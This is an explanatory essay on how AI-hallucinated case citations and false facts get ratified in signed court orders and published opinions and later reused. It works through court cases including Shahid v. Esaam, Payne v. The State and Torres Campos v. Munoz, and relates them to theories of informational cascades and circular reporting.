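# When institutions ratify AI errors that later systems treat as ground truth

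## How can an AI error become an official fact?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting which words are likely to come next. They learned to do this from vast amounts of human text. Much of that text is accurate, so much of what they write is too, but a likely sentence can still be false. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a precedent may get the name, court and date of a case that never existed. A plausible false statement or invented source like this is called a hallucination. Models often state such falsehoods confidently, as Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) points out, so readers can't detect them from the tone. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* also lists false quotations, false reasoning and false holdings (a holding is the point of law that a case decides). Someone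 who confirms only that a case exists will miss these errors.

A hallucination in a chat window misleads whoever reads it. It can mislead more people once an institution adopts the text as its own, as when a judge signs an order or a journal publishes a paper. That act is ratification, whether or not anyone checked the text first, and a ratified false statement is an accepted error. Court orders, transcripts, official reports and journal articles are authoritative records, which means other people may rely on them without checking them again. That is much of the reason for having such records.

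AI systems also rely on records. In retrieval, a system searches for documents and bases its answer on what it finds. At a legal technology conference, a speaker advised lawyers to load the Texas statutes into a tool's library and then tell the tool to draw on them (ABA Journal, 2026). This is sensible advice if the library is accurate. A record can also enter a training corpus, the text a model learns from. A user can open a retrieved document to see where an answer came from, but may have no document to open when the answer comes from training, which changes the model's internal numbers.

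### The chain from error to fact

Five things have to happen before people and machines treat a hallucination as settled, and showing that each one happened takes its own kind of evidence.

1. A model produces the error. The best proof is the output itself, in a saved chat, or an admission by the person who used the model. An invented source alone is suggestive, since people garbled and made up citations long before chatbots.
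2. A person submits it. A lawyer files a brief, a contractor delivers a report, an author sends in a manuscript. The dated document is the evidence, together with a search that fails to find the source it cites.
3. An institution adopts it. Here one needs the signed order or the published report with the error still in it, as in the California case *Torres Campos v. Munoz*. A false citation in a lawyer's brief does not show that a court accepted it.
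4. An index stores it. A legal database, a search engine or a scholarly catalog takes in the record, or a developer adds it to a training corpus. Anyone can test a public index by looking for the entry, and for any correction attached to it. Training corpora are harder, because outsiders often cannot search them.
5. A person or machine reuses it. It is not enough that two documents contain the same invented case, because both writers may have got it from the same model. One needs a sign of descent: a citation to the earlier record, say, or a copied misprint. For a machine, the sign might be a log of the documents it retrieved, or an answer that changes when an experimenter takes the record away.

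An AI error can be stopped at any step before it becomes an official fact, and it is often stopped early. Cronkite News (2025) describes a Florida lawyer who submitted AI-generated authorities in eight related cases. The judge noticed and did not adopt them, and the lawyer must now attach the sanctions order to every complaint he files in that district for two years. The same article quotes the legal scholar Frohock on the worse outcome, in which hallucinations "might then appear in a court order and sway an actual dispute". Frohock presents this only as a possibility. Much writing on this subject starts from a documented submission and then discusses reuse as though the steps in between had also been documented.

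### Why deferring to records is reasonable

Nobody can personally verify every statute, rainfall figure and clinical trial on which a decision depends. Courts have had to decide when a written record can replace a witness, and their reasons help show what people assume when they defer to records. US evidence law generally excludes hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true, but it makes exceptions for business and public records. The official notes to those rules, reproduced by govinfo (2013), attribute the reliability of business records to systematic checking, habits of precision formed through regular work, the experience of businesses that rely on the records, and the duty of those who make them to be accurate. The exception for public records is justified by the assumption that officials will do their duty and the likelihood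 that they will not remember the details without the record.

According to the notes, this reasoning fails if the person who supplies the information has no duty of accuracy. In that case "an essential link is broken", however carefully the information was written down. The standard illustration is a police report that contains a bystander's story. The officer is acting in the regular course of work but the bystander is not, and in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930) New York's highest court held such a report inadmissible. A chatbot's output is in much the same position as the bystander's story. A clerk may transcribe an invented citation perfectly, but the record's official form gives no assurance that the case exists unless someone in the institution has looked it up.

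Deferring to a record assumes that someone checked it. When several records agree, deference also assumes that they are independent of one another, and it depends on this second assumption more than people tend to notice.

Suppose a reader has no idea whether a claim is true, so the odds are 1 to 1. The reader then finds a record that states the claim, and records of this sort are nine times as likely to state it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent record multiplies the odds by nine, so one record raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and three raise them to 729 to 1, or 99.9%. Records are independent if, given whether the claim is true or false, a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the others more likely.

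Now suppose that there is one original record and two copies. The copies repeat the original's claim whether it is true or false, so each multiplies the odds by 1, and they stay at 9 to 1. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent records will put the chance of error at 1 in 730. The actual chance is 1 in 10, which is 73 times as large.

Philosophers disagree about how far this goes. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers how a novice should decide which experts to trust, and relies on the idea that an opinion wholly dependent on another adds no support. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, calls this the non-independence principle and argues that it is not true in general. It seems to fail when the copier filters what it repeats. Suppose an agency does no research of its own, but repeats every true claim that others publish and rejects half of the false ones. It is then twice as likely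 to repeat a claim if the claim is true, so its repetition raises the odds that the claim is true from 9:1 to 18:1, or about 95%. A copy can therefore add support if the copier might have rejected the claim. This closely ties together the two assumptions behind deference, because a second official record adds nothing to the first if nobody checked the claim before repeating it.

### Cascades, circular reports and woozles

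The problem predates AI. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how sensible people can end up copying a mistake. An informational cascade occurs when a person's best choice, after watching others act, is to follow them and disregard his or her own private information.

In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private signal that is right with probability *p*, greater than one half, and sees what earlier people did but not what they knew. The first person follows the signal. If the first person adopts and the second has an unfavorable signal, the evidence balances and the second person tosses a coin. If the first two both adopt, a third with an unfavorable signal will adopt anyway, because two adoptions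 outweigh one signal. From then on everybody copies, so later choices reveal nothing and further adopters do not make the crowd any less likely to be wrong. The long-run chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice is (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²). This is about 6% when signals are right 90% of the time, the strength of the records in the example above, and about 25% when they are right 70% of the time.

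A mistaken cascade can persist because people see one another's actions but not the reasons for them. If they could see one another's signals, a long enough run of contrary evidence would change their minds. A judge's signature on an order is such an action. It shows that the judge approved the text, but not what the judge looked up. Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that a modest amount of new public information can end a cascade, because cascades rest on little information. This is encouraging for anyone trying to correct an accepted error, provided the correction reaches the people copying it.

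Circular reporting occurs when a single source looks like several. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* gives an example from before the Iraq war. In October 2001 the CIA's operations directorate reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq, and in February 2002 it issued a more detailed report that included the supposed text of the agreement. Both reports relied on information from the same foreign government service. An analyst who counted them as two confirmations would have made the mistake in the arithmetic above.

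The "Woozle effect" describes something similar in scholarship, where repeated citation makes a claim seem better supported than it was in its source. The name comes from Winnie-the-Pooh, who hunts a Woozle by following tracks in the snow that multiply because they are his own. Typically, one author reports a finding and its limits, another cites the finding without the limits, and later authors cite both. In 1980, a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Other authors cited it more than 600 times, increasingly as evidence about patients who took painkillers at home. The letter was real and the journal eminent, but readers trusted the citations without reading the letter itself.

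### Haber's "invisible ripple effect"

People have turned errors into official facts without AI. The most developed account of what AI adds is *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a 2026 article in the *Arizona State Law Journal* by Eldar Haber, who teaches law at the University of Haifa. Haber argues that AI errors can enter professional networks, spread through connected systems and compound until nobody can tell them from legitimate knowledge. Unlike deepfakes, this process requires no intent to deceive, and unlike the industrial accidents that safety theorists study, it requires no dramatic breakdown.

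The main idea he presents as new is duplication. People tend to make different mistakes. One lawyer misquotes a case, another misreads a statute, and colleagues catch the errors piecemeal. A model can give the same invented precedent to lawyers in different firms, or the same spurious study to doctors in different practices. Because the error turns up separately in each place, it looks like consensus. This does add something to the older ideas. An investigator can trace circular reporting to its common source by following citations, but no citation links two lawyers who used the same chatbot, so their filings look independent by every ordinary test.

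There is some evidence for the duplication, but it comes from programming. Haber cites an analysis by Spracklen and colleagues of 576,000 samples of AI-written code, in which up to 21.7% of the software packages that models recommended did not exist. When the researchers repeated their queries, the models consistently repeated 43% of the invented names. Haber gives no comparable figure for invented court cases.

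He is less convincing on how the ripple effect differs from cascades. Early in the article he calls it a distinctive form of information cascade, but later he says the mechanisms differ fundamentally, because professionals are taken in by authoritative-looking text before anyone else has endorsed it. This is a fair account of how an error enters the record, since the first lawyer to file an invented case is relying on a machine's output rather than on what other people have done. But a lawyer who later cites the case because a court order contains it is following a predecessor's action, which the 1992 model describes very well.

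Haber expects the objection that professionals have always made mistakes and that AI may reduce the total. He replies that fluent output triggers automation bias, the tendency to overrate what a machine produces, so strongly that critical evaluation becomes "nearly impossible". The bias is real, but "nearly impossible" is an overstatement. The research he cites studied pilots and, by his own summary, also found that those who felt accountable made significantly fewer such errors. Judges and editors are also accountable for what they sign.

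Most of his examples show AI errors entering the courts. He counts 979 court cases worldwide, as of March 2026, in a database of filings with AI-generated citations, and each is there because somebody caught the problem. He also reports that a search of federal opinions from 1980 to 2022 found no lawyer sanctioned under Rule 11, which governs the honesty of filings, for citing a nonexistent case, compared with more than 75 documented federal cases since 2023. The search required the words "citation" and "nonexistent" close together, so it would have missed a judge who wrote "fictitious", but the rise is too steep for wording to explain. The rise is in submissions that courts detected, so it doesn't measure how many errors courts adopted.

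In Haber's other examples, institutions did adopt false material. A White House health commission released a report in May 2025 with fabricated sources, probably generated by AI, and later revised it. *PLOS ONE* retracted an article with 18 references that nobody could verify. Houston's school district approved AI-generated teaching materials with factual errors for 130 schools. Haber doesn't trace a later document that relied on the false material in any of these cases. His evidence for medicine is even weaker. He writes that medical protocols incorporate flawed studies, but the source he cites is an article warning that AI could lead to clinical error.

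A few cases come closer to showing how an error spreads. Faulty AI-written sports stories appeared in fifteen newspapers owned by Gannett, an American chain, because the newsrooms took the same feed. The stories contained unfilled placeholders, so readers spotted the errors and mocked them. In the best case, again from software, someone uploaded a package under a name that models had invented, and users downloaded it thousands of times before anyone detected it. But public package repositories accept uploads from almost anyone, so no court, agency or journal had vouched for the package, and Haber's theory depends most on that kind of ratification.

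Haber concedes much of this in his footnotes. He writes that cases that come to light are those in which detection worked, and that the absence of known hardened errors should not be taken as proof that there are none. That is true, but it is not evidence that there are many, and failures to find invisible errors should not count as support for the theory. He proposes no formal method of detection, but he says persistence and uptake would distinguish a ripple from an ordinary mistake. Both become visible in retrospect, when later documents carry traces of an earlier, unverified one. Researchers can look for these traces one error at a time, starting from a record whose history is known.

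## How do invented cases get into signed court orders?

Some of the best-documented histories of these errors are in court files, because lawyers file dated papers at every stage and appeal judges can make them explain what they did. Since 2025, appeal courts in Georgia and California have found invented cases in several orders that trial judges had signed. Each time, a lawyer for one of the parties had apparently written the order.

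### Why lawyers write judges' orders

It is common for one side's lawyer to draft the judge's ruling. After a hearing, a judge may announce the result and tell one of the lawyers to put it in writing. Some judges ask both sides for drafts before deciding, and then adopt the winner's. The draft, called a proposed order, can be anything from a single line to a full account of the facts and the law, with citations to earlier cases. The opponent may get a chance to object to the wording. The judge then signs the draft, edits it or writes something else, and the signed version becomes the court's order.

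*Unoriginal Sin* (Richmond, 2013), a study of what it calls judicial plagiarism, explains that busy courts copy lawyers' briefs to resolve cases faster. Lawyers don't usually mind. Senior lawyers advise junior ones to write briefs that courts will be tempted to copy, and one law teacher tells students that a brief pasted into the court's opinion was the best he could have written.

In Georgia, a judge may ask one party for proposed findings if the other parties know about the request and can respond. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) reproduces this rule from the state case *Cuyler v. Allstate* (2007). The rule protects the other parties' right to be heard, but it does not require the judge to look up the cases cited in the draft.

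### What appeal courts thought of copying before AI

The leading federal authority is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that even findings copied word for word from a lawyer's draft are the court's own. An appeal court can reverse them only if they are "clearly erroneous", a hard test to meet. The trial judge had set out his essential findings in a memorandum and asked the winner's lawyer to expand them. A federal appeal court thought this justified a closer look at the result. The Supreme Court disagreed, though it criticized verbatim adoption and recognized that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate.

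The facts in *Anderson* favored the judge. He had supplied the framework, the losing party had responded to the draft at length, and the final version differed considerably from the draft. The deference also covers only findings of fact. As Richmond notes, appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, so *Anderson* does not protect an invented precedent on appeal. Until somebody appeals, the order binds the parties even if the cases it relies on are invented.

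Other courts have been harsher. In 1961 a federal appeals court said that a judge who lets a lawyer write the opinion fails "to perform his judicial function." Another wrote in 1990 that a judge could not photocopy a brief and issue it as an opinion, because briefs are partisan. A third held in *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004) that *Anderson* did not extend to whole opinions, because an opinion is supposed to prove to the parties that the judge worked through their arguments.

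All of this criticism is about whether the judge had thought about the case independently, which his colleagues tried to tell from the text. LLRX quotes a 1985 example, *Andre v. Bendix*, in which a trial court had adopted 54 of the 55 pages of the plaintiff's brief, including its typographical errors. The decision also referred to numbered "Facts" that were not in it but in a different document of the plaintiff's. But the judge had made changes in some 94 places, mostly deletions, and this satisfied the appeal court that he had at least read the brief. Such changes would not have shown that he had looked up the cases, and a judge who reads and edits a draft closely can still adopt an invented precedent.

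False material could get into court orders this way long before chatbots. In 1992 a Georgia court adopted verbatim an opinion that the State had drafted in the case of Lawrence Jefferson, a death-row prisoner. The opinion discussed statements supposedly made on his behalf by a witness who had not testified, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010). The Death Penalty Information Center describes a Texas judge who received 204 proposed findings from the prosecution, based on more than 800 pages of testimony, and adopted them all the next day without hearing from the defense. A brief from NACDL, an association of American criminal defense lawyers, argued that verbatim adoption was typical when Alabama prisoners challenged death sentences, and that it produced serious flaws. Both of these accounts come from advocates. In one Alabama case, a state court adopted an 89-page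 order from the attorney general's office word for word, and according to the Death Penalty Information Center a federal court then said it was bound by the state court's "findings".

In the Canadian case *Cojocaru*, a lawsuit against a British Columbia hospital, the trial judge took 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his reasons almost verbatim from one side's written submissions. The province's appeal court set the judgment aside because it could not treat the reasons as the judge's own analysis. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the copying was not enough to overcome the presumption that judges act with integrity. It said courts should set aside a judgment only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently. Richmond does not understand how this judge passed that test.

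*Cojocaru* concerned copied reasoning, and nobody suggested that the law in it was invented. Outsiders can't tell whether a judge who copied a sound paragraph thought hard about it and agreed. An invented case would make the Canadian test easier to apply, because a judge who copied the citation cannot have read the case.

### Three Georgia orders

The first Georgia case began with a divorce. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from her husband, Sufyan Esaam. He obtained the divorce after notifying her by publication, a method for people who cannot be found. She asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused, in an order that Esaam's lawyer appeared to have prepared. The order relied on two cases that did not exist, both of which the lawyer had already cited in her response to Shahid's request.

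In *Shahid v. Esaam*, an appeal to the state's Court of Appeals, Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, appeal judges normally presume that the trial judge acted properly, which is why the losing party in *Cuyler* had failed. But Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the court, held that Shahid had rebutted the presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself. The court vacated the order (canceled its legal effect) and told the trial judge to hold a new hearing. It also fined Esaam's lawyer $2,500, the most the law allows. She had ignored Shahid's point about the invented cases and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were either fictitious or irrelevant. She cited one of the fictitious cases to support a demand that Shahid pay her fees.

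The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* says that US courts had probably received hundreds of filings with invented citations by then. But its writer, posting on a blog written mostly by law professors, had never before seen a court note that a judge had included one. The case is strong evidence that a court adopted invented law, but weaker evidence about AI's role, because Watkins made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order and could only speculate that AI had helped with the later brief.

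In the second case, the lawyer admitted it. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for chasing and shooting a driver who had left the scene of a collision. She asked for a new trial, and in September 2025 the trial judge refused in an order largely prepared by Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney. Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026) reports that at the end of Leslie's oral argument in March 2026, the chief justice asked her about at least five citations to cases that did not exist and five more to cases that did not support the point. Leslie said she did not believe the citations were in the order she had prepared and added, "That order was revised." The district attorney, her superior, later told WSB-TV, a local station, that this was not so.

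Two days after the hearing, the court ordered the State to explain nine of the citations in the trial judge's order. Leslie then acknowledged that she had used AI to draft both the order and the State's briefs opposing a new trial, and had not verified the cases. The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) records that she identified twelve more bad citations in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief. She had listed one of the twelve as a real case that did not support her point, but the justices could not find it, and they found another misused case that she had missed. Both were also in the trial judge's order, bringing its total to at least eleven faulty citations.

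The justices unanimously vacated the order in May 2026 and sent the case back for a new one, which neither side's lawyers may prepare. They suspended Leslie from practicing before them for six months, required twelve extra hours of legal education, and urged trial judges to review proposed orders with the awareness that AI may have written them. Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, dissented in part, but only about blame. She "vehemently" declined to admonish the elected district attorney, who had apologized, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The majority replied that it had admonished the district attorney's office and not her personally.

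Payne has not yet benefited from any of this. The court did not decide whether she deserved a new trial. Her lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, complained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) that the remedy for the State's mistake was months or years more in prison while she waits.

Five weeks later the Court of Appeals found another trial court order that relied on at least one hallucinated case. Three Black former principals had sued a school district for race discrimination, and the appeal judges held the district immune from some of the claims (Elletson, 2026, *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*). *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman) quotes the key passage of the decision, *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order, which also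 misquoted real cases, applied federal law on motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination and ignored binding Georgia precedent. The judges called it "troubling" that counsel had submitted such an order and "regrettable" that the trial court had noticed none of the errors.

Given the length of that list, the trial judge seems to have signed the order with little review of any kind, and AI only made the lack of review easier to see. A skipped citation check, which is tedious work, could explain the invented case if it were the only flaw. But a judge doesn't need a database to notice that an order applies federal rules to a motion in a Georgia court.

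### The dog custody case

*Torres Campos v. Munoz* is the most instructive of these cases because lawyers on both sides handled the invented authority before the court adopted it, and one of them then pointed to that adoption. The State Bar of California's training materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, include the full March 2026 opinion.

Two years after Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership, Torres wanted shared custody of their dog, Kyra. A paralegal friend sent Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody battles by a blogger using the name Sassafras Patterdale. The article described *Marriage of Twigg* (1984) as a "watershed" California Supreme Court decision on the emotional well-being of the parties. No such case exists, and the volume and page number given for it lead to a criminal appeal.

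Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Bonar, who was representing her for free, heard about the article at a family dinner. Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer, relying on *Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995). The second citation was also false, although a real *Teegarden* from 1986 deals with financial support for a disabled husband. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a sworn declaration to the court. Torres filed a reply disputing her statements but did not point out that *Twigg* was fictional.

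A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard the dispute in September 2024, made no visitation order, and told the lawyer for Torres, who had lost, to write up the result. Some trial courts commonly have parties summarize a ruling in this way, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases*. The lawyer submitted an order that cited both *Twigg* and *Teegarden* as the law on pet custody, and the commissioner approved it as matching the oral ruling. The commissioner has since become a judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*.

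The order has the same false volume, page and year for *Teegarden* as Bonar's letter, so one citation almost certainly came from the other. It is less clear how the citation reached the order. Munoz's declaration mentioned only *Twigg*, which suggests that Torres's lawyer took *Teegarden* either from the letter or from something said at the hearing. Nobody transcribed the hearing, and Bonar later said she could not recall whether anyone had argued the cases there.

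On appeal, Bonar cited both cases again. This time Torres's lawyer checked them and told the court that they were "invented case law". Bonar replied that both were "valid, published precedents", accused her opponent of incompetence, and added two more volume references and a date of decision for *Twigg*, all of them false. When the court demanded a copy of *Twigg*, she admitted that it did not exist. She said she had mistakenly assumed that the citations "had already been vetted" because they appeared in papers on file with the trial court. The court fined her $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar.

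*Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) treats Bonar's explanation as the most important part of the case. Mixon, a managing attorney in another district of the California Court of Appeal, writes that a fabricated authority looks more legitimate with each official document it enters, so the next person sees a citation that has been through the legal process rather than a Reddit post. "Citation laundering" is a good name for this. Of the statements in these cases, Bonar's comes closest to direct testimony that ratification led someone to reuse an error.

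Bonar's testimony is not very good evidence, though. She had relied on *Twigg* in her letter before there was any order, so the commissioner's signature cannot have first convinced her. She was also explaining herself to judges who had caught her out, and she later gave a somewhat different reason, that she had felt obliged to defend the order as written. The signature may have made her more confident, and she did tell the appeal court that the trial court's reliance on *Twigg* supported her side. A lawyer with no part in the original dispute who found *Twigg* in the order and believed it would be much stronger evidence of laundering.

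It is also unclear whether the error began with AI. The judges described *Teegarden* as "apparently generated by AI", and Bonar conceded that she might have got some of her information about both cases from AI tools. But nobody established how *Twigg* got into the Reddit article, and a human blogger could have made it up.

### Should a party lose the right to complain?

Torres argued that the order had to be reversed because it relied on fictional law. The appeal court agreed that the commissioner had erred. Family courts have discretion over pets, but a court abuses that discretion when it relies "in material part" on nonexistent cases, even if it could have reached the same result by legitimate reasoning. Torres still lost because he had forfeited the argument. His own lawyer had drafted the order and put the citations in it, and a party generally cannot raise an objection on appeal that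 it could have raised in the trial court but didn't.

The forfeiture rule has much in its favor. The lawyer who types a citation into an order can check it more easily than anyone who comes later, and the court was confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error. The rule also discourages gamesmanship. Without it, a losing lawyer who spotted a fake case in the draft could stay silent, wait to see whether the client was content with the outcome, and raise the fake case on appeal if not. The judges could have excused the forfeiture, but thought that doing so would also excuse the lawyer's breach of her duty to the court.

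On the other hand, Torres's lawyer was recording a ruling against her client when she wrote the order, not making an argument. If the commissioner had mentioned *Twigg* at the hearing, an accurate record of the ruling had to include it. She could and should have told the commissioner that the case was not real, but failing to do so is a lesser fault than introducing the case. The court named Munoz and Bonar as responsible for introducing it. Their side kept its victory, although Bonar had to pay.

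A month before the ruling, Mixon (2026) proposed in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that California treat fabricated authority as reversible error in itself. An appellant must normally show that an error did some harm. Mixon argued that nobody can assess harm when a decision rests on cases that do not exist, because the appeal judges cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Watkins had taken a similar view in *Shahid*, which the California judges cited with approval. Yet Mixon wrote favorably of the forfeiture ruling. The two positions are compatible, since a party excused from proving harm can still be required to object in time, but together they would leave some orders based on invented law in force.

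This seems to me the ruling's main weakness for anyone who cares about the record as well as the litigants. Forfeiture settles which of two parties should bear the consequences of a mistake, but other people may read the order, and they forfeited nothing. The court could have required a new order without the false citations, as the Georgia Supreme Court did two months later, and still left Kyra where she was. In the court's defense, another round of litigation about a dog would have cost both parties money, and the court stated plainly in a published opinion that both cases are fictitious. That helps anyone who finds the opinion, but it does not change the order in the trial court's file.

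### Why nobody noticed in time

American judges depend on each side to expose the other's mistakes. Invented cases should be easy to catch this way, since an opponent who finds one gains a great advantage. In *Payne* the defense could have found them in the State's brief before the judge ruled, and again in the order. Fleischman told the justices that he had not noticed them. After the hearing he looked more closely and said there was "no question" that AI was responsible, so the errors were not hard to recognize once he had a reason to look.

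Lawyers are used to opponents who stretch a precedent or quote it out of context, and they usually respond by arguing about what it means. Asking whether the case exists takes a different kind of suspicion. Torres's lawyer had good reason to attack *Twigg* but instead copied it into the order. Shahid's side did catch the invented cases, but no court acted on the problem until the appeal. It is unclear from Berman's account of *Henry County Schools* who found the hallucinated case.

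False citations are harder to catch in a proposed order because it comes after the arguments. In *Shahid*, *Payne* and *Torres Campos*, one side had used at least one of the false citations in a brief or declaration to the trial court before it appeared in the draft order. If nobody objected the first time, the judge could easily take that silence as a sign that the case was sound. The losing side also has little reason to study the wording of an order when it objects to the result.

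California had already adopted a standard under which judges who use generative AI should verify its output, including material that others prepare on their behalf. Mixon read this as covering lawyers' proposed orders. On the day his article appeared, the *Torres Campos* court extended a footnote in its opinion to say that, on its face, the standard seems to apply only when judges or their own staff use AI. The court added that checking lawyers' drafts was equally important. A judge in Fulton County, Georgia, now has a rule for drafts as well, in *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026). Errors in lawyers' drafts call for different precautions than errors that begin with judges or their staff. In the orders described here, the parties supplied the invented law and the judges failed to stop it, whereas in some federal opinions that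 judges later withdrew, the false material came from the judges' own offices.

A judge's check can catch invented cases, as a California insurance dispute showed in 2025. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case, had to decide which documents the insurer State Farm could keep confidential. A lawyer for the policyholder used AI to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second law firm, who put its research into their brief without knowing it came from AI. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. State Farm had no chance to check them either, because the two sides filed at the same time.

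In his order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and looked them up to learn more, but found that some did not exist. He wrote that he had almost put them in a judicial order, which he called the "scarier outcome." He denied the policyholder the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

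Wilner found the problem because he was interested in the cases, not because he particularly suspected AI. The false authorities described the law roughly correctly, so a judge who already knew the subject might have felt no need to read them. Wilner told the lawyers that he could not verify two citations, and later the same day they thanked him for catching them and sent back a brief without those two. About half a dozen other errors remained, and he learned of them only after he had ordered the lawyers to explain where the first two came from.

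## What happens to a faulty court opinion after it is published?

A federal judge's opinion has more readers than the order about Kyra, which mattered mainly to the two people who wanted her. Lawyers search new opinions for rulings that might help their clients, reporters quote them, and legal databases copy them. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI, but in both cases someone had already used the faulty version.

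### An intern's research

CorMedix, a New Jersey drug company, makes a solution meant to prevent infections from catheters. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company had misled them about its chances of getting the product approved. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals denied the company's request to dismiss the suit.

A law school intern had researched the opinion with ChatGPT. Neals (2025) explained in an October letter to the federal courts' administrative office that the intern told nobody and broke the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Draft opinions normally went through several rounds of review, including a check with citation software, but this one went onto the docket, the court's public list of filings, before any of those reviews.

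Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, wrote to the judge about the errors on July 22. His letter, summarized in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, listed three cases that the opinion had got backward. In *Dang v. Amarin* (2024), for example, a court had rejected the shareholders' argument that executives must have known about problems with a core product, but the June opinion said the court had accepted it. Five of the opinion's quotations did not appear in the decisions it cited for them. The opinion also quoted the company's chief executive as saying that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", which the shareholders had never alleged.

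All three courts had actually dismissed the claims, so the mistakes made the law look more favorable to shareholders than it was. The opinion was therefore attractive to anyone suing another drug company. Plaintiffs suing Outlook Therapeutics in the same federal district submitted it as supplemental authority, a new decision that a party brings to a judge's attention after filing its main arguments. Lawyers at the firm Cooley then pointed out some of the errors, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would withdraw the submission.

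The Outlook case is better evidence of reuse than Bonar's explanation in the dog custody case. The Outlook plaintiffs relied on a decision because a court had issued it, while Bonar had relied on *Twigg* before any court did. However, the plaintiffs may have wanted the decision only for its result, and there is no sign that the judge in their case acted on it.

Their use of the opinion may have helped expose its errors. Lichtman's letter, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), told Neals that lawyers in the Outlook case had already raised these issues. Citing the opinion against a second company gave a second set of defense lawyers a reason to check its citations. In an adversarial system, each new use of a source also creates an opponent who would like to discredit it, which could counter the entrenchment Haber expects as errors spread.

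On July 7, Grabar Law Office (2025) also used the June ruling to advertise for CorMedix shareholders. The advertisement did not spread the opinion's errors, because it repeated only the outcome and the general legal test.

Neals had the opinion removed from the docket on July 23, stating that it had been "entered in error." In the 60-page replacement of August 19, Neals (2025) again refused to dismiss the suit. He disclosed in a footnote on page 10 that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it, but he did not mention AI or the false quotations. The footnote is easy to miss, and when Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Neals that October to ask what had happened, he complained that the replacement did not refer to the earlier decision at all (Grassley, 2025).

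### The Mississippi order

The other judge was Henry Wingate, who on July 20, 2025 temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities. Wingate (2025) later wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from material on the docket. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), the order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants who had not been sued. It also misquoted the law and cited sworn declarations by four people who did not appear in the case.

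These errors were mostly false facts rather than false precedents, so the first people to reuse them were reporters. According to the order, Jackson State University had told its faculty not to discuss gender theory or systemic racism. The state attorney general's office said that neither the complaint nor the evidence supported this. By then the Associated Press (2025) had reported the claim as an example of the law's effects, attributing it to the judge. Mississippi Free Press' *Judge Blocks Mississippi’s Ban on Diversity, Equity and Inclusion* has the same sentence word for word and lists an AP journalist among its contributors, so someone who read both articles had only one source. Neither article carries a correction.

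The reporters quoted Wingate correctly, and a news story that accurately attributes a claim to a judge stays accurate after the claim is discredited. But readers will still take the claim as information about Jackson State.

The State's lawyers objected on July 22, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. The new version was stamped as filed on July 20, and the old one disappeared. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) noted that the replacement still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeals court decision that does not seem to exist.

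On July 28 the State asked Wingate to explain the errors and restore the original opinion to the docket. In a motion quoted in ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*, the State argued that press reports had repeated the faulty parts and that the confusion would be hard to clear up with the original "erased from the docket." Wingate refused. He called the mistakes clerical and wrote that he owed no further explanation, a line ABA Journal used in the headline of *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*.

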